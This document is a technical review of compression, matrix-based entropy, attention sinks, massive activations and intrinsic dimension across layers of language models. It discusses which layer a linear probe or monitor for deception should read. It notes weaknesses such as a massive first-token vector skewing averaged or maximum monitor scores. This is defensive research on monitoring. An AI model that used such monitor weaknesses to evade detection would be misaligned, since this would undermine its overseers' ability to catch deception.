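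To connect this with the older experiments, they also computed the binned entropy of the noisy layers. It rose and fell with the mutual information, although the values differed. They concluded that the binned estimates of 2017 had tracked clustering. Shwartz-Ziv's thesis cites their work as having clarified the geometric effects of compression.

These networks remain realistic with a little noise added. On handwritten digits, an image network made about 50 errors in 10,000 both without noise and at a noise level of 0.1, and 86 at 0.2. But the method does not scale to wide layers. Goldfeld and colleagues cite a proof that any good estimator of this kind needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Even for the small tanh network, their guarantee required 4 billion samples, and they used 4 million after checking that more made no difference. A residual stream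 vector has thousands of entries, far too many for this method.

### Exact counts and infinite ensembles

Lorenzen and colleagues avoided estimating mutual information by training the 2017 network with every activation rounded to one of 256 values. Each layer took the rounded values of the previous layer as input. The 256 values serve as the bins, so counting how often each pattern of activations occurs over the 4,096 inputs gives the exact mutual information.

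Over 50 runs with each activation function, the output layer first gained and then lost information in both networks. With tanh, the last hidden layer also compressed, while the information in earlier hidden layers stayed almost constant. With ReLU, no hidden layer compressed. These results confirm the main finding of Saxe and colleagues without any measurement error. A tanh network with 8-bit activations does lose information that no later layer can recover, so the compression reported in 2017 was not purely an artifact of binning.

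How much information a layer loses depends on its precision and width. With 16 values per activation, more layers lost information but the network fitted the data worse, which suggests that coarse bins remove differences the network needs. With ordinary 32-bit numbers, the layers lost almost nothing. On handwritten digits, Lorenzen and colleagues saw small compression phases in ReLU layers only when they narrowed the network to 16, 8, 4 and finally 2 neurons, which limited its accuracy to about 90%. Wider networks exceeded 95%, and their hidden layers kept almost all the information throughout training, even at 8 bits. Language models are far wider, so an exact count would most likely be constant across their layers too.

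Shwartz-Ziv and Alemi (2019), in *Information in Infinite Ensembles of Infinitely-Wide Neural Networks*, used the random starting weights as the source of noise. They considered an infinite collection of infinitely wide networks trained on the same data. For any input, the outputs of these networks follow a normal distribution, and a formula gives its mean and variance at every moment of training. The mutual information between the input and the output of a randomly drawn network is then finite, and they could calculate bounds on it.

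The ensemble's output contained little information about the input. On artificial data for which the best possible trade-off is known, the ensemble came close to that trade-off if training stopped at the right time. But Geiger and Lorenzen and colleagues both list this study among those that found no compression phase, and in Geiger's reading, overfitting appeared as a rise in information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv, who had run the 2017 experiment, and Alemi wrote that the good performance of such ensembles challenges the claimed connections between information theory and generalization. Their result does not apply directly to a monitor, which always reads the same model through its probe, whereas the ensemble's output contains little information about the input partly because nobody knows which network produced it.

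### Compression as geometry

Geiger's review covers 20 sets of experiments that plotted networks in the information plane. Six found compression, five found none, and nine had mixed results. Only nine included a position on whether compression causes generalization. Two supported the claim, six rejected it, and one reported evidence both ways. *Entropy and mutual information in models of deep neural networks* (2018), one of the six that rejected it, concludes that the relationship "remains elusive". *Information Plane Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Matrix-Based Renyi's Entropy* (2019) suggests a link between compression and overfitting, because training is commonly stopped once performance on held-out data stops improving, which can happen before the compression phase begins.

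Geiger attributes the disagreement to the studies measuring different things under the same name. He argues that, for most estimators, a falling estimate in a network without noise is consistent with a change in geometry, in which the activations either form clusters or become more compact overall relative to the bins or the assumed noise. Two studies with different estimators can therefore report opposite results for the same network without contradicting each other. Geiger still considers the information plane useful as a summary of this geometry.

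Later work limits how far one can equate compression with clustering. *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning* (Adilova, Petzka and colleagues, including Geiger, 2026) compares about 500 trained models across eight architectures and five datasets, all with built-in noise. It measures clustering as the spread of activations within each class divided by the squared distance between the class centres, so a low value means tight, well-separated classes.

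Among networks that learn how much noise to add, those with less information about the input tended to have looser classes. The rank correlation between information and class spread was −0.83 on test data. These networks can lower their information by adding noise, without moving activations closer together. In networks with a fixed amount of multiplicative noise, the correlation was weaker, at −0.46 on the training data, and it turned positive under some training settings. These results are compatible with the finding of Goldfeld and colleagues, because they followed individual networks through training at a fixed noise level. A linear probe needs well-separated classes, but a low I(X;T) is not by itself evidence that a layer has them.

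### The best case for the theory

Supporters of the theory can answer that compression may help generalization even if it isn't necessary. *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* gives this answer a proof. An earlier bound, which *Bounding generalization error with input compression* (2022) traces to lectures Tishby gave around 2017, depended only on I(X;T). It fails when the layers below T have learned from the same data, because those layers can memorise the training examples while T keeps little about a typical input. The newer bound adds a term for this. With high probability, the gap between the error on new data and the error on the training data is at most of order

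√((I(X;T|Y) + I(φ;S) + 1) / n)

up to logarithmic factors. I(X;T|Y) is the information T keeps about the input beyond what the label Y already tells, φ is the part of the network up to T, S is the training data, and n is the number of examples.

The paper also answers the objection about arbitrary bins. Its bound can use I(X;T|Y) computed with any bins, but it adds a penalty for how much the network's loss could change if each activation were replaced by its bin. Coarser bins lower the information and raise the penalty, so choosing convenient bins is not enough to make the bound small.

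In 540 image networks, the average information about the input had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the gap in loss. The linear correlation was only 0.21, but it rose to 0.85 when the predictor was instead the sum of both terms at the layer where that sum was smallest. This is considerably better evidence than a few curves from a 40-neuron network, but it is still correlational. For example, the networks differed in the strength of their penalty on large weights, and such a penalty can reduce both the measured information and overfitting.

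One version of the theorem applies almost directly to probes. If the layers below T were trained on other data, as they are when someone trains a probe on a finished language model, the term I(φ;S) drops out. The bound is then lowest for the layer with the lowest I(X;T|Y). But in the transformers covered by the proof of Nikolaou and colleagues, this quantity, like I(X;T), is the same at every layer, so it cannot rank them. Bins could produce differences between layers, but they would also bring the added penalty. Even then, the bound covers only new examples from the same source as the training data, and a monitor often has to work on examples from elsewhere. The bound also limits only the gap between training and test error, so a probe that does equally badly on both would satisfy it.

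### Compression while a language model trains

Most of these experiments used small classifiers. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) applies the information plane to the training of OLMo2 7B, a large language model with about 7 billion parameters. The model predicts the text that follows, so that text takes the place of the label. The study reports two phases, in which the representations first gain information and then slowly approach the bound set by the information bottleneck as the model's loss levels off. It concludes that training compresses the data close to optimally for predicting what comes next.

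This is the closest match so far between the 2015 theory and the kind of model that monitors read. Where the proof of Nikolaou and colleagues applies, the exact mutual information stays constant during training, so this result does not support the earlier claim that it falls. Any measured loss of information there has to concern the coarser arrangement of the activations. A representation can also approach the bound without forgetting anything, by gaining information about the following text.

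The more important limit for someone choosing a layer is that these two phases describe how a model changes during training. A builder normally receives a finished model and has to compare its layers with one another. Even if the model compressed its training data well overall, signs of deception may be easier to read at layer 20 than at layer 40, or the reverse.

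## The fall in entropy in the middle layers of language models

Researchers who study trained language models measure compression from the first layer to the last, whereas the earlier experiments followed each layer across training. They also use matrix-based entropy instead of mutual information, which is hard to estimate for vectors with thousands of entries and is probably the same at every layer in most transformers. Matrix-based entropy avoids both problems because researchers can compute it from the activations of a single prompt. In many models it falls steeply in the early layers, stays low through the middle and rises again near the end. Researchers call this dip the compression valley. Most of it comes from a single token, usually the first, whose vector grows far longer than all the others, yet the dip is the main evidence for the claim that middle layers compress their input to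 its meaning.

### Matrix-based entropy

Matrix-based entropy measures how evenly a set of activation vectors spreads over perpendicular directions. For a single prompt, the vectors of its tokens at one layer form the rows of a matrix X with singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σᵣ. If pⱼ is the share of the total squared length that lies along direction j, which is σⱼ² divided by the sum of all the squared singular values, the entropy is

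H(X) = −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ

The natural logarithm gives the entropy H in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The maximum entropy is ln r. The exponential of the entropy, e^H, is the effective rank, roughly the number of directions in use. Many plots show the normalised entropy H / ln r, which lies between 0 and 1.

The shares depend on squared lengths, so a token whose vector is 10 times longer than the others counts 100 times as much.

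### Better embeddings from intermediate layers

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) drew wide attention to the valley in entropy. To find which layer gives the best text embeddings (vectors that represent a whole text for a later task), they tested every layer of several models on 32 tasks from a standard benchmark, including sorting customer requests by intent, clustering scientific papers and recognising toxic comments. The models were transformers that generate text from left to right (Pythia and Llama 3), the bidirectional transformer BERT, and Mamba, which processes text with a recurrent mechanism instead of attention.

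On nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one. The average gain ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. The last layer has to prepare the prediction of the next token, and Skean and colleagues suggest that this makes it too specialised for other uses.

They then computed the entropy of each layer on Wikipedia text. In Pythia, entropy fell far in the middle layers and then rose again. The drop was larger in bigger models, across versions from 14 million to 1 billion parameters, and it grew during training. In BERT, entropy stayed high in every layer, and in Mamba it varied less across layers than in Pythia. An image model that predicts the next patch of a picture also had a drop in entropy, and its middle layers performed best, while four image models with other training objectives improved all the way to the last layer.

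Skean and colleagues explain the dip in entropy as an information bottleneck. They argue that a model that predicts one token at a time tends to prune non-local details in its middle layers and then expand the relevant features. In Pythia 410M, layers with lower entropy tended to score better on the tasks. This is weak evidence because it compares the few dozen layers of one model, and any two curves that both bend in the middle will correlate.

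Their results also raise two problems for this explanation. BERT has no pronounced valley, but its intermediate layers also outperformed its last layer, so a valley isn't necessary for good middle layers. Mamba also predicts one token at a time but doesn't have a valley as deep as Pythia's, so this training objective alone does not produce one that deep.

The paper's theory doesn't show that low entropy is better either. In one theorem, higher entropy within prompts allows a model to separate different prompts better, because strongly compressed tokens limit the separation. Skean and colleagues therefore describe the middle layers as a balance between too much and too little compression. The theorem also assumes that all token vectors have the same length, which is far from true in the layers where the entropy valley occurs.

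### One token that dominates the matrix

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) offers a different explanation, which connects the valley to two known oddities of language models. Shwartz-Ziv, who ran the 2017 experiment with the tanh network, co-wrote both this paper and *Layer by Layer*.

Massive activations are entries of the residual stream that are a thousand to a million times larger than typical ones. They occur on a few tokens, most often the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token that many models place before every text. Attention sinks occur because an attention head's weights over the current and earlier tokens must sum to 1, even when none of those tokens is relevant. Many heads then put most of the weight on the BOS token. They copy almost no information from it, so they change almost nothing.

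Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues ran 7,500 school mathematics problems through six models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters: two versions of Pythia, Llama 3 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 7B and Bloom 1.7B. At every layer, they measured the length of the BOS vector, the use of the BOS token as a sink, and the entropy. In the layers where the length of the BOS vector jumped by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, the entropy dropped and nearly all heads began to use the BOS token as a sink. Changes in the length of the BOS vector from one layer to the next had an average correlation of −0.9 with changes in the entropy.

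In each model, the jump came at the same layer for every text, such as layer 5 in Pythia 410M. The curves looked much the same on program code, ordinary prose and harder mathematics. In Pythia, the massive activation, the sinks and the valley appeared together after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps. Three models with 70 to 120 billion parameters showed the same pattern in single-prompt tests.

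The entropy has to fall when one vector is this long, as the paper proves. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Let α be the fraction of R that lies along the direction of the first token, so α is 0 if all the other vectors are perpendicular to it and 1 if they are all parallel to it. Then

σ₁² ≥ M + αR

The bound σ₁² ≥ M + αR holds because σ₁² is the largest total squared length that the vectors have along any single direction. Along the direction of the first token, that token contributes M and the others contribute αR in total.

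Now let c = M/R. Dividing by the total squared length, M + R, shows that the leading direction has a share of at least p = (c + α)/(c + 1). If p is at least 1/r, the entropy cannot exceed

−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) + (1 − p) ln(r − 1)

The first two terms are the entropy of a yes-or-no question whose answer is yes with probability p. The last term is the most entropy that the remaining share, 1 − p, can add, which it does when spread evenly over the other r − 1 directions. As the first token grows, p approaches 1 and the expression approaches 0.

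Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues compared this limit with the entropy they measured in Pythia 410M. In the early layers, the limit was far too high to be informative. In the middle layers, the measured entropy was very close to the limit, even when they left α out of the calculation. The length of one token therefore almost determines the entropy in those layers, and the arrangement of the other tokens hardly affects it.

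### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has 99 tokens whose vectors all have length 1 and are all perpendicular to each other. Their entropy is ln 99, or about 4.6 nats, which is the maximum for 99 vectors. Adding a token in front of them whose vector has length 1,000 and is perpendicular to all the others raises the total squared length from 99 to 1,000,099. The new direction's share of that total is 0.9999, each of the other 99 has about 0.000001, and the entropy falls to about 0.0015 nats.

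| Length of the first token | Share of the leading direction | Entropy (nats) | Normalised entropy | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No such token | 1.0% | 4.60 | 1.00 | 99 |
| 1 | 1.0% | 4.61 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 10 | 50.3% | 2.98 | 0.65 | 19.7 |
| 100 | 99.0% | 0.10 | 0.02 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 99.99% | 0.0015 | 0.0003 | 1.0 |

The 99 original vectors are the same in every row, so a linear probe that reads them has the same scores, AUROC and detection rate whether the entropy is 4.6 or 0.0015. In this example α is 0 and the leftover share spreads evenly, so the theorem's limit equals the true entropy.

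The rise in entropy near the end of a model can be just as uninformative. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the BOS vector usually stops growing or shrinks a little in the late layers, while the vectors of the other tokens become much longer. In the example, multiplying the 99 vectors by 1,000 brings the entropy back to 4.6 nats without changing their directions. A probe can compensate by dividing its weights by 1,000.

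The data processing inequality leads to the same conclusion. If the middle layers had discarded part of the text, the later layers could not have recovered it, no matter how much the entropy rose. As with the saturated tanh units of 2017, a measure of compression falls sharply even though the inputs may remain fully distinguishable.

A massive first token can still distort a monitor's scores unless the monitor excludes it. In a left-to-right model, the first token receives no information from the others. If it is always the BOS token, its vector at a given layer is the same for every text, so it contains no information about the text. If the monitor averages its scores over all tokens, the BOS token's constant score is divided by the number of tokens, so the average could depend on the length of the text. If the monitor keeps the maximum instead, the highest score could come from the BOS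 token every time.

### Removing the massive activation

The example is artificial, and real tokens are not perpendicular to each other. To find out how much of the valley the first token causes in real models, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prevented the massive activation from forming. In Llama 3 8B, the first layer's MLP produces this activation, so they set that MLP's output for the BOS token to zero and left the rest of the model unchanged.

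The BOS vector then stayed at most twice as long as the other vectors, instead of growing hundreds of times longer. The entropy stayed between 0.4 and 0.5, whereas it fell to 0.02 in the intact model. The share of heads with an attention sink, which was between 0.85 and 1 in the intact model, dropped to 0. The paper gives the entropies in bits, but its plots show normalised entropy, so 0.5 most likely means half of the maximum. The other tokens are therefore unevenly spread even without the massive activation, which is unsurprising for words from one text.

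Qwen2 7B and Pythia 410M build up their massive activations over several layers. Removing one stage of this buildup partly restored the entropy, and removing all of them eliminated the fall in entropy. The effect on attention sinks was less consistent, since in some models they persisted after the entropy had recovered.

This experiment also helps explain a result from Skean and colleagues, who measured entropy at several points inside each layer. They found only mild compression in the outputs of the attention heads and MLPs, and a steep fall in entropy only after the model added these outputs to the residual stream. One explanation is that an early MLP writes a very large vector into the stream, which keeps the stream's entropy low until a later layer removes the vector, whatever the layers in between add. This is simpler than Skean and colleagues' interpretation, which was that the residual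 stream filters out noise.

### The case that the valley does useful work

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues think the valley is more than an artifact of one long vector. They propose that language models process text in three phases, which they call Mix-Compress-Refine. In roughly the first 20% of the layers, attention spreads broadly and tokens exchange information. Then the massive activation appears, and until about 85% of the depth most heads use the first token as a sink, which nearly stops the exchange and keeps the tokens from blending into each other. In the last 15%, the vectors' lengths even out and the heads attend to specific positions, such as the previous token, to help predict the next word.

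Their main evidence that the middle phase is useful comes from linear probes, which they trained at every layer of five models on four multiple-choice benchmarks and a set of film reviews labelled by sentiment. Accuracy peaked between 25% and 75% of the depth and then declined. They also repeated the 32 embedding tasks of Skean and colleagues on larger models and found peaks in the same range, 10 to 20% above the early and late layers. But when they used the model's own output layer to turn intermediate activations into answers, accuracy in the larger models barely improved until about 40 to 60% of the depth, then rose towards the end. They conclude that classification benefits from compression, because the relevant features concentrate in fewer dimensions, while generating text needs the full depth.

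The peaks are relevant to monitors, which use the same kind of probe, but it is doubtful that compression causes them. The middle phase covers 65% of the depth, so a layer picked at random would fall inside it about two times out of three. The entropy also counts mostly the dimensions of the BOS token's vector, and lengthening that vector does not concentrate the features of the other tokens. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues could have tested the link directly by training probes on the model with its massive activation ablated, but they used the ablation only to measure entropy, sinks and vector lengths.

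The probes also had only one pass through the training data, with the same learning rate at every layer. The vectors of ordinary tokens become much longer in the second half of the network, so that learning rate can suit some layers better than others. Part of the difference between layers may therefore come from probes that had not finished training.

Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, makes a stronger case that the compressed region matters. He studied 14 models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and measured the effective rank of each prompt's token vectors after subtracting their average. In nearly all cases, this rank reached a minimum between the first and last layers. The minimum stayed at the same layer when he reworded the prompts or changed the order of the answers, and it was absent before training.

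Eliasof then altered the activations at that point. In two models, he removed all but the leading 25% of the directions, which lowered the accuracy of the answers by about 7 percentage points. In another experiment, he replaced the vectors of one candidate answer with those of a different answer, and the model chose the replacement in about one case in ten.

These results show that the model uses what the compressed region contains, but they don't show that it has compressed the text into a few directions. If it had, deleting the weakest 75% of directions should have done no harm. The loss of 7 points means that directions with a tiny share of the squared length carry information the model needs, as the 99 ordinary tokens do in the worked example. The damage was also not specific to the entropy minimum. The largest effect on the comparison of answers occurred within one layer of the minimum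 in only one of 12 combinations of model, benchmark and amount deleted, and the effect was often larger a few layers later.

The minimum itself may have the same cause as the valley, because subtracting the average doesn't remove the effect of a massive first token. In the worked example, the average vector has a length of about 10 and points almost entirely along the first token, so subtracting it gives the other 99 vectors a large shared component. Rescaling all the vectors to the same length afterwards, as Eliasof did in one of his checks, leaves those 99 almost parallel. He also found that MLPs lower the effective rank at the minimum while attention raises it, which is consistent with an MLP writing the massive activation.

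Even if the valley is useful to the model, its lowest point is a poor guide to the best layer. In Qwen2.5-7B, entropy was lowest at a relative depth of 0.11, but the model's intermediate answers were most accurate at 0.74. In Llama 3 8B, the BOS vector is very long in almost every layer, so the valley includes nearly all of them. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the layers with the lowest entropy do not give the best embeddings. Measurements of intrinsic dimension divide a model's layers in yet another way.

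### How the architecture changes the valley

If massive activations cause the valley, a change to the architecture that prevents them should weaken it. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found massive activations, sinks and a valley even in OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models, whose architecture could plausibly have prevented them. Each attention head in these models has a learned option to put its weight on no token, so it doesn't need the BOS token as a sink. The researchers suspect that the models still need the BOS token to supply a constant signal, because the learned option can absorb attention but cannot add anything to the residual stream.

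Gemma 7B reaches the same state in a different way. Its BOS vector is already long at the start, and the early layers shorten the vectors of the other tokens. This reduces R, so c = M/R grows and the entropy falls, even though M does not grow. Monitoring only the length of the BOS vector would miss this fall in entropy.

Gated attention has a much larger effect. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiplied the output Y of each attention head by a gate computed from the current token's activations X:

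Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW)

Here W is a matrix of learned weights, σ maps each value to between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. A gate near 0 switches off that part of the head's output, so the head can output almost nothing without using an attention sink. In a model with 15 billion parameters, gating reduced the largest activation per layer from 1,053 to 94 on average, and the share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. Perplexity, a measure of error in predicting text, fell from 6.03 to 5.76, and the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose from 58.8 to 60.8.

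The gate's effect depends on where it is placed and whether it responds to the input. When Qiu and colleagues placed it earlier, on the vectors that the heads copy, the largest activation fell to 125 but the first token still received 30% of the attention, so sinks can exist without massive activations of the usual size. A gate that ignored the input left both largely in place. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) confirms that only gates that depend on the current activations remove both, with little effect on perplexity, and interprets sinks as a substitute for such gates.

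This interpretation can reconcile the good performance of gated models with the finding in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) that eliminating sinks completely made models worse, while weakening them moderately made them better. A model probably needs some way to switch off its attention heads, but it doesn't need a massive activation to do so. The function that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues assign to the middle phase could therefore be real, even though the low entropy is a side effect of how most models perform it.

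Qiu and colleagues did not measure matrix-based entropy. The theorem only sets an upper limit, so without a massive activation the entropy can be high but doesn't have to be. *Variable-Width Transformers* (Wu, Sieberling and colleagues, 2026) measured it in a model whose layers narrow until 75% of the depth and then widen again. At the narrowest point, a layer reads and writes only about 30% as many entries as in a standard model of the same size. Entries that a narrow layer doesn't use skip it unchanged and become available again when the layers widen.

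With 2 billion parameters, this narrowed model predicted text slightly better than a standard transformer of the same size, with a loss of 2.726 against 2.751. The standard model's normalised entropy fell close to 0 in the middle layers. The narrowed model's entropy fell in the early layers but then stayed clearly higher. So, by this measure, the model with a real bottleneck in its middle layers compressed less than the model without one.

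Part of this difference could come from Wu and colleagues' measurement, which included the entries that bypass the narrow layers and so still hold the varied contents of earlier layers. But if one token's vector had been a thousand times longer than the rest, the entropy would have been low even with these entries included, as the table above illustrates. So the narrowed model probably has no massive activation of the usual size.

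The important question for monitoring is whether probes get worse when the massive activation shrinks. Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, come closest to testing this. They trained two versions of Pythia-410M, one with gated attention and one without, and the gates reduced their measure of massive activations from 320 to 67. They also trained linear probes at each layer to predict the next token. By the end of training, the probes had similar cross-entropy in the two models, and leaving out the first token made little difference. Both models are small, and predicting the next token is a different task from detecting deception, but the ungated model lacked the clear advantage we would expect if massive activations made the middle layers easier for linear probes to read.

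## Intrinsic dimension and lexical tests of the middle layers

A layer can have low entropy and high intrinsic dimension at the same time. In the middle layers of Pythia 6.9B, the token vectors of a single prompt have very low matrix-based entropy, which Skean and colleagues interpret as compression. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) found that the same model reaches its highest intrinsic dimension at about this depth, which they call an expansion. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* reports that some layers near the middle of other models are poor for telling sentences apart by meaning. Much of the conflict between entropy and dimension arises because the two groups measured different vectors, but the conflict over meaning is harder to resolve.

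### Estimating dimension from nearest neighbours

The usual estimators rely on how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from a point. If points are spread evenly along a line, doubling the distance doubles the number of neighbours. On a flat sheet, it multiplies the number by four, and in d dimensions by 2^d. In a high-dimensional cloud, the second-nearest neighbour is therefore hardly farther away than the nearest.

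The TwoNN estimator uses only these two distances. Let μ be the distance from a point to its second-nearest neighbour divided by the distance to its nearest. If the density of points is roughly constant nearby, the average of ln μ is 1/d. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, give the resulting estimate for n points as

d = n / Σ ln μᵢ

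Suppose four vectors from a larger sample have these distances:

| Vector | Nearest neighbour | Second-nearest | Ratio μ | ln μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 11.0 | 1.10 | 0.095 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 8.4 | 1.05 | 0.049 |
| 3 | 12.0 | 14.4 | 1.20 | 0.182 |
| 4 | 10.0 | 10.2 | 1.02 | 0.020 |

The logarithms add up to 0.346, so the estimate is 4 / 0.346, or about 11.6 dimensions. Ratios of 1.2, 1.5, 2 and 3 would give about 1.7. Actual studies use thousands of vectors. Many replace TwoNN with GRIDE, which compares more distant neighbours, such as the 32nd and the 64th, because distances to the nearest neighbours are sensitive to noise.

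### Why dimension can be high where entropy is low

One extremely long vector, which can push matrix-based entropy almost to zero, barely affects this estimate. It is too far away to be a near neighbour of any other vector, and its own ratio is close to 1, so it adds almost nothing to the sum. In a sample of 10,000 vectors, it would change the estimate by about 0.01%.

Most studies of dimension in language models don't include the first token's massive vector. Cheng and colleagues, for example, compared thousands of texts using only the last token of each, which can draw on all the earlier ones. Skean and colleagues and Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues instead computed entropy over all the tokens of one prompt, including the first.

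Schulte and Rügamer provide the most useful evidence that the difference in vectors matters more than the difference in formula. They computed both the GRIDE dimension and the matrix-based entropy on the last-token vectors of 10,000 Wikipedia prompts in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B. The entropy rose strongly in the early layers and fell in later ones, closely following the dimension. So the entropy valley comes from measuring the tokens within a prompt, since the same formula gives a peak across prompts. A monitor has to tell texts apart, so the spread across prompts is more relevant to it.

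This agreement between entropy and dimension doesn't always hold. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026), a study of how models represent time horizons, reports that TwoNN dimension fell with depth in five of seven models while effective rank rose. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) counted how many principal directions are needed to capture most of the variance. In the middle layers, this count moved one way in BERT, Gemma and Llama and the opposite way in GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia.

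### What the estimates actually measure

These numbers are all estimates, not the true dimension of a layer. Schulte and Rügamer prove that the true dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next if each layer stretches distances by at most some fixed factor, as standard transformer layers do when their inputs are bounded. Yet the estimates rise in the early layers of all three models they tested. For text, the true dimension is zero at every layer, because there are only countably many possible prompts and a countable set of points has dimension zero. Much like exact mutual information, it therefore can't be used to compare layers.

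The intrinsic dimension estimates describe geometry at the coarser scale of distances between sampled texts. Schulte and Rügamer found that last-token vectors grow longer and move apart with depth. In the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grow by similar amounts, which brings their ratios closer to 1 and raises the estimate.

Estimates of intrinsic dimension also depend on the choice of texts. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, built sets of 10,000 passages that each ended in a noun, and varied the number of different nouns from 1 to 10,000. With 100 nouns, each noun ends 100 passages. An estimate from the 32nd and 64th neighbours then mostly compares uses of the same noun, while one from the 128th and 256th measures a different quantity because it has to compare different nouns. In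 Qwen3-8B, nouns seemed to have a higher dimension than prepositions in nearly every layer, but the order reversed once Osman and colleagues matched the two groups for the number of different words and the number of examples per word.

The peak in the middle layers passed this check because it appeared both within and between words. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026), which used TwoNN, also found this peak in every model tested. It reports a second, late peak in OLMo, Pythia and Qwen. The late peak calls for more caution, because Osman and colleagues produced a sharp late peak just by choosing a neighbourhood size on the border between the two quantities.

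### Which side of the peak carries the most meaning

Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) concluded in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* that meaning is clearest after the peak in intrinsic dimension, where the dimension has fallen again. They mainly studied transformers for proteins (ESM-2) and images (iGPT), and averaged the vectors of all tokens in each input. To measure meaning, they counted how many of an input's nearest neighbours shared its label.

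In the protein models, the intrinsic dimension peaked in the first third of the layers, at about 20 to 32 depending on model size, then fell to between 5 and 7 and stayed there for more than half of the depth. In these low-dimensional layers, about 80% of a protein's neighbours belonged to its family, compared with 40% in the last hidden layer. The families consisted of distantly related proteins with similar structures but very different sequences. In the two larger image models, the dimension had a local minimum at a relative depth of about 0.4, where neighbouring images also most often showed the same thing.

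Valeriani and colleagues therefore proposed choosing the layer where the intrinsic dimension reaches a local minimum after the first peak, which requires no labels. Their evidence for language was preliminary. In Llama 2 70B, neighbouring sentences most often had the same sentiment at the first minimum, at a relative depth of 0.3, but the dimension curve had three peaks and two minima.

Cheng and colleagues tested language models more thoroughly and placed the important change inside the peak. They ran 20-token passages from three text collections through OPT, Llama 3, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral, all with 32 layers and about 7 or 8 billion parameters. The peak began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20, except in OPT, where it lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. The peak shrank when they shuffled the words and was absent before training. Across the 15 combinations of model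 and text collection, an earlier onset went with lower error in predicting the next token (rank correlation 0.65).

They also trained small nonlinear probes at every layer. Accuracy at recovering a sentence's length or particular words dropped as the dimension rose. Accuracy at detecting swapped words, reversed clauses or an out-of-place noun or verb reached or came close to its maximum within the peak. The accuracy of linear classifiers for film-review sentiment and toxic comments also levelled off there. In OPT, the dimension peaks later and the probes levelled off later too, which strengthens the evidence that accuracy is tied to the peak rather than to a fixed depth.

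Cheng and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to method, since Valeriani and colleagues averaged over tokens and scored meaning by nearest neighbours. The scoring difference could matter a lot, because neighbours share a label only if the label accounts for much of the distance between vectors, whereas a linear probe can work if just one direction separates the classes. Extra dimensions can therefore lower the nearest-neighbour score without lowering the probe's accuracy.

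The two results also conflict less in practice than in interpretation. In most of the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, probe accuracy stayed high after the peak, so a probe at the following minimum would have done about as well as one inside the peak.

Studies that use activations to predict brain scans disagree in the same way. Cheng and Antonello (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, found that how well a layer predicts the scans closely follows its intrinsic dimension. But *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) found that the best predictions came from layers after the high-dimensional phase.

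### Testing whether meaning outweighs wording

The lexicality study tested directly whether a layer's representations depend more on meaning than on wording. Each test has three sentences: an anchor, a paraphrase, and a distractor that reuses the anchor's words but changes its meaning. For example, the anchor "A motorcycle is parked inside of a building" has the paraphrase "The building contains the parked motorcycle", and the distractor replaces "inside" with "outside". A layer passes if its representations of the anchor and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to that of the distractor.

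The study included about 130,000 such tests on Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, with and without instruction tuning, and on two models trained to produce embeddings. Failures occurred at every depth. Success often dipped in the middle layers before recovering when each sentence was represented by the average of its token vectors, and tended to stagnate in those layers when only the last token's vector was used. Only the later layers separated paraphrases from distractors more reliably, and even the embedding models often failed when the distractor changed an attribute or a relation.

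The study then used separate probes for wording and meaning. For wording, it used a linear map to convert each token's activation back into that token's input embedding. This worked very well in the first layers, worst in roughly the middle half of the network, and somewhat better again later. For meaning, it ran a standard embedding benchmark at every layer. Scores for classification, retrieval and sentence similarity rose at first, fell at a relative depth of about 0.4 to 0.6, and recovered towards the top. The best layer was usually among the last few, though not always the very last.

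The weak region covered the layers where entropy within prompts was lowest and where it began to rise. Meaning separated cleanly from wording only in later layers, after entropy had begun to rise. This contradicts Skean and colleagues' view that low-entropy layers tend to give the best embeddings.

### What could reconcile the results

Some of the difference comes from the task. In the lexicality study, reranking scores were nearly flat across depth and clustering scores generally improved with depth, so neither dipped in the middle. An average over many tasks can therefore peak at different depths depending on which tasks it includes.

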